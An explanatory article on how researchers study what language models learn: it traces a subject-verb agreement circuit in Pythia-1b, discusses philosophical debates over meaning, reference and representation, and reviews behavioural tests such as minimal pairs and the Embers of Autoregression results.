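# How Language Models Generalise and Represent Meaning: What Scientific Analysis Has Found

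## What do researchers study when they analyse a language model?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Because the engineers do not write rules of grammar or facts about the world into the network, researchers use experiments to find out what it has learned and in what form. These researchers come from computer science, linguistics, psychology and neuroscience, and they use methods from those fields. They test how a model responds to carefully chosen sentences, measure the numbers it computes while processing them, change those numbers to see how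 the output changes, and train models on altered text to see what the learning depends on.

### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. The easiest way to see what a transformer contains is to follow a short text through it, such as "The keys to the cabinet", which an English speaker would continue with "are" rather than "is". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced sentences of this kind through Pythia-1b, a small open model with about a billion weights, so we can describe what happens to this example at several of the steps.

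A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. Each of the five words here is one token, but rarer words are split into pieces, which need not mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model looks up a vector for each identifier and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, whose individual units are the model's neurons. In Pythia-1b, each vector is a list of 2,048 numbers, and there are sixteen layers with eight attention heads each.

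Neither kind of component overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the update in one line:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add, and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward network adds. The running total is the residual stream, and its state at one layer for one token is an example of an activation. The stream is an obvious place to measure because it is the only channel that links components across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition.

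Attention heads move information from one token to another. From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

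The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when query $i$ and key $j$ match well. The sum excludes later positions, so the vector at "keys" can't contain information about the cabinet, while the vector at "cabinet" can draw on the whole phrase. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this effect with the word "bat". Its vector might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. The feed-forward network, by contrast, processes each position separately.

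In the example, the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", so it has to get the plural number of "keys" to that position. Yao and colleagues found ten neurons, spread over layers 1 to 12 (counting from 0), that respond strongly at the subject when it is plural. These neurons' activations are about the same for singular nouns as for words that are not nouns. One attention head in layer 13 then copies the information to "cabinet", and one of the head's 256 dimensions carries nearly all of the effect. Eight neurons in the last two layers respond to the copied information and shift the balance between "is" and "are", most usefully by making the correct form more likely, although some have the opposite effect. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had already described a similar arrangement in another model, Gemma 2B, where one head represents the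 subject's number along a single direction and later neurons respond to it.

Finally, the model multiplies the last vector at "cabinet" by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Picking is a separate step with its own settings, such as "temperature", which changes the probabilities without changing the network. In an example from *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a teaching tool that runs the older model GPT-2 in a web browser, the word "visualize" has a 73 per cent chance of coming next at a low temperature and a 22 per cent chance at a high one.

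Yao and colleagues avoided this complication by comparing probabilities directly. Their model, Pythia-1b, passed a pair of sentences if "is" was more probable than "are" after "The key to the cabinet" and less probable after "The keys to the cabinet". It passed 94.8 per cent of such pairs. When they took the activations of the eighteen neurons and the one head from one sentence of a pair and put them into the other, the balance between the verbs moved 83 per cent as far as it would have if they had changed the noun, which is a large share for so few parts. They acknowledge that the account is incomplete: a second head and some neurons at "to" also carry number, they chose the neurons partly by manual judgement, and they left out the first layer's feed-forward network, where the number signal may originate, because disabling it wrecked the model.

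### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Pythia-1b and GPT-2 are base models, which means they have only been pretrained. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make the token that actually came next in the text more probable. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To make a chat model, developers train a base model further. Keller and Eisenmann describe the usual stages: instruction tuning on examples of requests and good responses; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely; and, for many recent models, a stage that rewards working through a problem in intermediate tokens before answering. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments because a verb probability in a base model reflects only pretraining, while a chat model's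 reply also reflects the later stages.

What researchers can study also depends on access. The companies behind many leading systems don't release the weights or training data, so outsiders can study only behaviour, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. This is one reason so much work on internals uses small open models like Pythia. Researchers can also download copies of Pythia saved at many points during training.

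Researchers know the model's training objective and data, can read every weight, and can record every activation on any input as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They still have to work out how the model predicts words, because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out, the objective reveals little about how a model meets it. Many different solutions predict the same words. A network might count which words tend to follow which, store long stretches of its training text, or compute something closer to a grammatical rule. The cabinet sentence rules out the crudest of these, because a count of adjacent words would favour "cabinet is", but many others remain possible. Beckmann and Queloz think that a single model typically contains a mixture of crude shortcuts and more general mechanisms. If so,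 there may be no single answer for a whole model, and researchers have to proceed task by task.

The training history of Pythia-1b shows that different mechanisms can produce nearly the same behaviour. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model already passed 99.0 per cent of the agreement pairs, and its accuracy barely changed after that. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number, but by step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important. The number of neurons needed at the subject to account for half of the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. By the end of training, it was smaller than when the model first learned agreement. Yao and colleagues also examined ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m with different random seeds, and in every run the three leading heads at the end were not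 the same three as at step 2,000. They guess that an early, diffuse solution serves as scaffolding for a leaner one, but they have not tested this explanation.

### Marr's three levels

To explain a language model, many researchers start from a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr held that an information processor needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In his example of a cash register, the problem is addition, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. The procedure might be to add column by column and carry, and the parts might be gears or a chip. Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models and match methods from cognitive science to its levels. The table is a condensed version of theirs.

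| Level | Question | Study of people | Study of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the problem, and what would an ideal solution be? | Comparing behaviour with optimal solutions | Reasoning from the objective of next-token prediction |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and processes approximate the solution? | Reaction times, errors, similarity judgments | Asking a model to rate the similarity of colours or tones |
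| Implementation | What physically realises them? | Recording from neurons, brain imaging | Locating circuits such as induction heads |

At the computational level, the training objective is a reason to expect a model to perform better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks like counting, where this should not matter. The similarity ratings in the second row are evidence about how a model organises a domain. When researchers converted a model's ratings of musical tones into a spatial map, the tones formed a helix with notes an octave apart close together. Human ratings produce the same shape. Induction heads, in the third row, are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it there.

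This scheme is awkward to apply to neural networks, as Keller and Eisenmann show, because the answers already available at its three levels leave out what the network has learned. The loss function defines the problem, the software specifies the matrix multiplications, and the hardware is made of ordinary logic gates. Every transformer of a given design runs the same multiplications whatever it has learned, much as the same processor can run a chess program or a payroll. The algorithm that remains to be found is in the weights. Ku and colleagues concede that the levels blur here, because the weights are both the procedure and the parts that execute it. The distinction between algorithm and implementation is still useful, because some findings can't be stated without it. For example, Tigges and colleagues (2024), cited by Yao and colleagues, found that in the Pythia models the algorithm behind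 a behaviour stayed stable through training while the components that implemented it changed.

### From the past tense to BlackboxNLP

Psychologists were analysing small "connectionist" networks for language long before such networks could write useful text, and they already used many of the later methods. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) traces this work back to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce English past tenses. They wanted to model how children acquire these forms, so they tracked the network's performance during training. They also built a version with eight inputs and eight outputs, which was small enough to describe exhaustively. A few years later, Jeffrey Elman trained recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a single internal state, to predict the next item in artificial sentences.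 By clustering the activations, he showed that the networks had learned to group words into lexical and grammatical categories. They also captured number agreement.

The modern revival had a similar subject. In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested whether recurrent networks trained on natural text matched verbs to their subjects in number. The hard items contain attractors, which are nouns that stand between the subject and the verb and differ from the subject in number, such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". Belinkov and Glass report that the language models handled many common cases but needed direct training on the agreement task to handle the harder ones. Yao and colleagues were still using a version of this test ten years later.

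Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, called this approach "artificial cognitive psychology". They studied image classifiers, but the method carried over to language models. Children who learn a new word for an object tend to extend it to things of the same shape rather than the same colour. To test for this bias, Ritter and colleagues gave a network a picture of an object along with two others, one matching it in shape and one in colour, and recorded which of the two the network grouped with the first. On a set of photographs from a developmental psychology laboratory, the network matched by shape 68 per cent of the time. They then compared fifteen copies of the network that differed only in their random starting values. All fifteen classified images about equally well, but the strength of their shape bias varied and had no significant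 correlation with accuracy. As with Pythia, a good score was not enough to tell which solution a network had learned.

In October 2018, Afra Alishahi, Grzegorz Chrupała and Linzen organised the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on what language-processing neural networks learn and compute. They reported 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). The main themes were manipulating inputs, decoding information from internal states, designing networks that are easier to explain, and testing networks on simplified or formal languages. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best-paper award for *Under the Hood* (2018), another study of subject-verb agreement. They trained a small classifier to read the subject's number from a recurrent network's internal state, then nudged the state in the direction that would correct the classifier's mistakes.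 This improved the network's own verb predictions. Belinkov and Glass singled the study out as progress, because most analysis at the time established only correlations.

The workshop has met every year since. The eighth, in Suzhou in November 2025, received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers (BlackboxNLP, 2025). The organisers set the ninth for Budapest on 28 October 2026. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) keeps most of the original themes, adds the reasoning, memorisation and steering of large models, and invites attempts to reproduce well-known results.

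People come to this research with three aims, and dispute how far each is attainable. The first is to explain the models themselves. The second is to learn about language and the mind, which was why Rumelhart and McClelland built their network. The third is to predict how an AI system will behave, above all on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ritter and colleagues pursued all three in one paper. They described their networks and derived predictions about people, for instance that among adults the strength of the shape bias should be unrelated to skill at learning a word from a single example. They also warned that anyone building a fruit classifier should be careful with these networks, because colour often matters more than shape in telling fruit apart. Success at one aim does not guarantee success at another. Ritter and colleagues based their warning on behaviour alone, and they state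 that they had not identified the mechanism that produces the bias.

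## What would count as a model representing a meaning?

Yao and colleagues could trace grammatical number through Pythia-1b because linguists agree on what number is. The word "keys" is plural, for example, and its verb has to match. The meaning of "keys" is harder to look for, because philosophers and linguists disagree about what a word's meaning is. A researcher looking for it inside a model first has to decide what would count as finding it.

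### Four things that "meaning" can name

The meaning of the word "coconut" might be its reference, the link between the word and actual coconuts. It might be its conceptual role, the relations between the concept of a coconut and other concepts, such as fruit, shell and palm tree. Some philosophers identify meaning with use, the things people do with a word when they talk to each other. The question "what do you mean?" is often about communicative intent. For example, someone who says "there's a coconut above your head" probably wants the listener to move.

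Experiments on a model can detect some of these more easily than others.

| Sense of "meaning" | What an experiment on a model could detect |
|---|---|
| Reference | Whether the model can pick out a coconut in a picture. If reference depends on a word's history, no test of the model alone can detect it. |
| Conceptual role | Which inferences the model draws about coconuts, and how its internal states for related words are arranged |
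| Use | Whether the model produces the word in suitable circumstances |
| Communicative intent | Whether the model's states track what a speaker wants. Whether it has intentions of its own depends partly on what an intention is. |

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose that anyone who claims a system's symbols are grounded, or connected to what they are about, should state their standard in advance. The standard might concern objects, inferences or social norms. A system may meet one standard and fail another, so a test of one sense of meaning can leave the others unsettled. Much of the argument about language models is between people with different standards in mind.

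### The octopus

The best-known argument that language models do not learn meaning starts from communicative intent. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to work out $i$ from $e$. Expressions also have conventional meanings, which stay the same from one context to another, but these too must connect to something outside language, because it has to be possible to check them against a model of the world. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

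1. Meaning links form to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form, because its whole training task is to predict strings.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for a learner to recover the link.
4. Therefore a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

A thought experiment about an octopus supports the claim that form contains too little information to learn meaning from. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus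 replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A is satisfied, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with real sticks and bears.

The bear example has turned out to be a poor prediction of how later models behave. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of A's plea, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models do far better in conversation, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that they reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. A defender of the argument can answer that these models learned from more than form. Bender and Koller exempt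 systems trained on data that specify how texts are related in meaning, and people's ratings of a chatbot's answers arguably count as such data.

It is less clear that any behaviour could count against the argument. Bender and Koller consider translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also offer another reading, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so a good score can't show that their conclusion is wrong.

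Bender and Koller's example from programming exposes a weakness in their premise about form. They say that a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub would fail if asked to run a program, because the code never shows what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get at the meaning of Java this way, but they count unit tests as partial grounding and say that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. That last condition looks too strong, because next-token training favours a network that predicts the stated result correctly, whether or not anyone has marked it as a test. Ordinary text also contains plenty of similar material, such as questions followed by answers and plans followed by outcomes.

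### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word does not need a link to the world to mean something. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither has an object to point at. On this view, even "postage stamp", which does have such objects, seems to get its meaning mostly from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". A country could issue stamps that were made of glass, larger than a house or available only online, and English speakers would still recognise them as stamps, because someone pays for them to have a letter delivered.

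A model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity causes those movements. To find out whether a particular model has learned the relations, they argue, researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because knowing its architecture, training data and objective is not enough. Some researchers have done this by comparing the arrangement of colour words in a model with human colour space.

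Piantadosi and Hill's examples count more against the theory that meaning is reference than against Bender and Koller's own definition, which allows intents to be about abstract things or a world that exists only in the speaker's mind. Their reply does show that meaning may come in degrees. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they agree that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like, but it might still have the rest.

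Conceptual role theory also has problems, several of which Millière and Buckner list. If a concept's meaning consists of its relations to all the others, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. It is also hard to explain how relations between symbols determine the conditions under which a sentence is true. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed a leading version of the theory, required the roles to connect sensory input to behaviour, and a model trained only on text has neither in any straightforward sense.

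### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires a link between words and the world but deny that a speaker needs experience to have that link. They describe ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The trail isn't about anyone. By contrast, a student named Luke, who has read one mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends the same words in a text message. His message is a false claim about Peano, because Gödel proved the result. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is wrong.

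This example belongs to the externalist tradition in philosophy, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. Externalists hold that a word refers to something because of the history of its use in a community. For example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. If externalists are right, the text that goes into a language model is more than bare form because its words have histories of use, and the model's "Peano" may refer to Peano for the same reason that Luke's does. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen are unconvinced by the usual arguments that it doesn't, but they do not claim to have shown that it does.

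Bender and Koller could be right even if Mandelkern and Linzen are too. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words are connected to. When Bender and Koller's octopus uses the word "coconut", the word might refer to coconuts even though the octopus could not find one.

In their published reply, *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object that the argument covers only a narrow class of words. It works for names like "Peano" and kinds like "water", but the history of "democracy" doesn't begin with an object, and "here" needs a speaker with a location. They also deny that words themselves refer. In their view, people use words to refer, and this requires communicative intentions that models lack. The point about "here" seems correct, and it limits what the externalist argument can show.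 The claim about intentions is more contested. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a similar point from within the externalist tradition, drawing on Kripke's view that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention, like a small child's, might be enough, and leave open whether models have one.

Millière and Buckner describe two proposed solutions to the problem. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can substitute for the intention, because engineers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) argues that mechanically repeating a word is enough to borrow its reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) raise a case in which a model invents a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with text characters. Neither proposal explains this case on its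 own, because the name has no earlier use from which the model could borrow a reference.

On the externalist view, testing a model cannot by itself show whether its words refer to anything. Suppose that ants accidentally traced a model's entire training text, and that someone trained a second model on photographs of the trails, transcribed into the same tokens. The two models could have identical weights and would behave identically under every test, yet only the first model's "Peano" could have inherited a link to Peano. Researchers who study activations therefore study something other than reference in this sense, which for most of them is representation.

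### When a state represents something

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, but philosophers of cognitive science want the concept to explain something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding offers three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

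Information here has a precise sense. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an internal state $R$ and a property $z$,

$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(z \mid R)$ is what remains once the state is known. If half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, the uncertainty about number is one bit. A state that always reveals the number carries one bit, and a state unrelated to number carries none. The measure is symmetrical, so smoke carries exactly as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. This is one reason why information can't be enough for representation.

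Information is often present in a system without the system using it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. This is why a model must also use the information to count as representing a meaning.

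The misrepresentation criterion lets researchers explain mistakes. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some internal state can misrepresent a word's part of speech. But it isn't obvious what makes a state wrong. If flies usually cause a certain brain state in a frog and bees sometimes do, the state might correctly indicate "fly or bee". Millière and Buckner explain that the usual solution is to appeal to the state's function. Evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so the state is in error when a bee triggers it. Training can give a neural network's internal states functions in a similar way.

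Yetman keeps the requirements of information and use, adds that the information must support robust behaviour, and drops the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, but a map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map will mislead someone who holds it upside down. These cases show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success, but not that something incapable of error could be a representation. The faulty map is itself a representation that is partly wrong.

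### Is the alternative a look-up table?

Yetman also argues that some behaviour of language models needs to be explained in terms of representations. The main rival explanation is a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. A look-up table can reproduce any finite pattern of behaviour, but it fails on inputs that aren't in the list, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't supply 13 × 12. Yetman's leading counterexample is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. At its best, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When Li and colleagues retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play and tested it on games that included them, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal.

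One objection is that a looser kind of table could do this. A translation program might sort words by the pairs of letters they contain, and then translate "kitty", which is not in its table, as *chaton* because it resembles "kitten". Yetman replies that such a program does have representations, because it compares the input with stored features. This reply defends the thesis but weakens it, since a program could represent pairs of letters without representing cats. Yetman takes no position on what models represent. Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that Othello-GPT tracks the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. If so, it is more than a look-up table, but it may not have a single coherent model of the game.

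Yetman does not think that behaviour alone can prove that a model represents a meaning either. In an earlier draft, Yetman describes Maha, who drives from work to her children's school by a route she has never taken before. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street, or known that taking every second right turn leads to the school. Finding out which would require looking at what guided her.

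### A thermostat, a word-frequency table and a moved key

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the heating on or off. The strip carries information about the temperature, and the device uses it. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip warms up and the heating stays off in a cold room. This counts as an error only if the strip's function is to indicate the room's temperature, and it has that function because its designers gave it one. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly notes that a thermometer and a rock both convey information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it.

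So the thermostat meets Harding's criteria, partly thanks to its designers. It also seems to meet Yetman's conditions, although Yetman contrasts representations with feedback loops that directly control a variable, and a thermostat can fairly be described as one. Stricter criteria are possible if this result seems too generous, but anyone who accepts it should conclude that representing something takes much less than understanding it.

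A table of how often each word occurs in a collection of newspapers carries information about the climate where the papers were printed, because it includes a count for "snow". While the table sits in a drawer, nothing uses that information. If a phone keyboard uses the table to suggest common words, the entries start to guide behaviour, and a scanning error that inflates a count will produce bad suggestions. The entries then represent word frequency. They still don't represent the climate, because the keyboard would make the same suggestions if the high count for "snow" came from reviews of *Snow White*. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable in its environment without having any state that represents it.

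The third case is a language model that reads "Ana puts the key in the drawer. Ben moves it to the jar. Where is the key?" and answers "in the jar". The answer is correct, but a model could get it by naming the last container in the text. A researcher can rule this out by adding a sentence about a box before the question. To apply the criteria, the researcher can then follow the procedure that Millière and Buckner set out for grammatical number:

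- **Information:** Train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict the key's location across many such stories, and test it on new ones.
- **Use:** Change the activations so that they indicate the drawer, leaving the rest alone as far as possible. The answer should change to "in the drawer". It would be stronger evidence if the model's answer about what Ben will find in the jar changed too.
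- **Misrepresentation:** Collect stories that the model gets wrong. If the probe reads the wrong container from the activations, and correcting them corrects the answer, then the mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the location.

Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Li and colleagues (2021) as evidence that language models update such states as a text goes on.

### Words or the world?

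A model could pass all three tests without settling what the state that the probe reads represents. The key exists only in a story, so the state might represent the location of an object, or the fact that "jar" is now the container word that goes with "key". Both interpretations predict the same answers in this experiment.

Millière and Buckner think there is good evidence that language models represent grammatical features. They attribute this to training, since a network that tracks the role of each word predicts the next word better. But this gives the network's internal states only the function of carrying information about language. To represent something in the world, a state would need a suitable connection to it, which the training text arguably provides, and also the function of carrying information about it. Butlin (2021) argues that next-token prediction does not supply that function.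 Mollo and Millière (2025) answer that later training can. When developers train a model on people's preferences, they favour internal states that help to produce accurate answers, and accuracy depends on facts outside the text. On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world.

Many philosophers dispute this, and Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether real language models, as opposed to Othello-GPT, use internal structures that mirror the world. If Mollo and Millière are right, a base model and the chat model made from it could contain almost the same state, with the same effect on the next word, yet only the chat model's state would be about keys and jars.

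## What can behaviour alone reveal?

People follow grammatical rules that they can't state, so psychologists who study language usually show them sentences that differ in one respect and measure a response, such as how long they spend reading a word. Researchers can test a language model the same way, measuring the probability it assigns to a word instead of reading time. This requires no access to weights or activations, so outsiders can test commercial models too.

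### Surprisal and minimal pairs

The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word $w$ in its context:

$$S(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.08 and "is" a probability of 0.02 after "The keys to the cabinet", their surprisals are 3.64 and 5.64 bits. The 2-bit difference means "are" is four times as probable. Both probabilities are low because many other words could come next, but the test concerns only the difference. Psycholinguists already used surprisal because people tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly.

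The two sentences are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the property being tested. Experimenters need this control because a model's probabilities depend on much more than grammar. Futrell (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 in *What can language models tell us about language?* The ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" has a total surprisal of about 49 bits, while the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" has about 55. This makes the ungrammatical string about 64 times as probable, presumably because its words are more common. No single probability cut-off could therefore separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

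In a minimal pair, most of these other influences cancel out. GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". This ratio also depends on how often a text begins with "The keys" rather than "The key", so researchers use many pairs to average out the quirks of individual sentences.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg applied this comparison to recurrent networks in their 2016 agreement study. In 2020, Alex Warstadt and colleagues extended it to much of English grammar with a benchmark called BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best models of the time handled agreement reliably but struggled with islands, parts of a sentence that a question word can't be linked to. For example, English speakers accept "I know what the man bought at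 the antique shop", but not "I know what the man bought and the painting at the antique shop".

Later results on islands are better, though linguists dispute how much better, partly because they disagree about what counts as passing. According to Futrell, his 2024 study with Ethan Wilcox and Roger Levy found that models had learned many island constraints, with some failures, from about as much text as a child hears. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir reported further failures on more complicated sentences, including ones where one question word fills two gaps, such as "I know which report he filed without reading". Futrell replies that if the same pattern had appeared in people's reading times, psycholinguists would have counted it as evidence that the readers tracked the dependency.

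### Predicting errors from the training objective

Minimal pairs test for abilities that linguists already expect people to have. To find weaknesses peculiar to language models, researchers can identify the problem that training rewards a model for solving, then predict how a good solution to that problem would behave on other tasks. Cognitive scientists call this rational analysis, and it belongs to Marr's computational level. Similarly, biologists would expect Clark's nutcrackers to have good spatial memory because they store thousands of seeds a year, and the birds do outperform scrub jays, which rely less on stored food.

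McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied this reasoning to next-word prediction. Their prediction that models do better when the correct answer is common text rests on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. When someone decodes a cipher, only one answer fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate and the second should not matter. But a network's estimates are rarely that exact. Suppose a model's estimate of fit is 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer that is twenty times as common in text. Multiplying the two factors then gives the wrong answer a relative score of 2, against 0.9 for the correct one. McCoy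 and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it computed these two factors, not that it does compute them.

To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and even less probable ones by shuffling the words. They then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven simple tasks, several of which used these sentences. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher used on internet forums to hide spoilers, which moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. They also compared common tasks with rare but equally simple variants. The table shows some of GPT-4's results, with the counting figures as Ku and colleagues report them.

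| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | The answer is 30 | 97% | The answer is 29 | 17% |
| Decode rot-13 | Probable sentence | 51% | Improbable word sequence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common version of the rules | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
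| Encode into rot-13 | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

The individual mistakes also fit the explanation. Asked to undo a shift of twelve places, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Its answer is fluent English but almost entirely wrong. GPT-4 spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly, so the mistakes probably don't come from not knowing how words are spelled, even though these models read tokens rather than letters.

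McCoy and colleagues say that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that any are impossible, and later models do much better. In 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that the model did about equally well on the common and rare variants of the original tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy, and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable.

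For o1-preview, the researchers could also compare the number of reasoning tokens, a measure that works even when accuracy is near its ceiling. OpenAI hid the reasoning itself but disclosed this number, and o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare kind of acronym than for the common kind. When the researchers made alphabetical sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", accuracy also differed between normal and reverse order.

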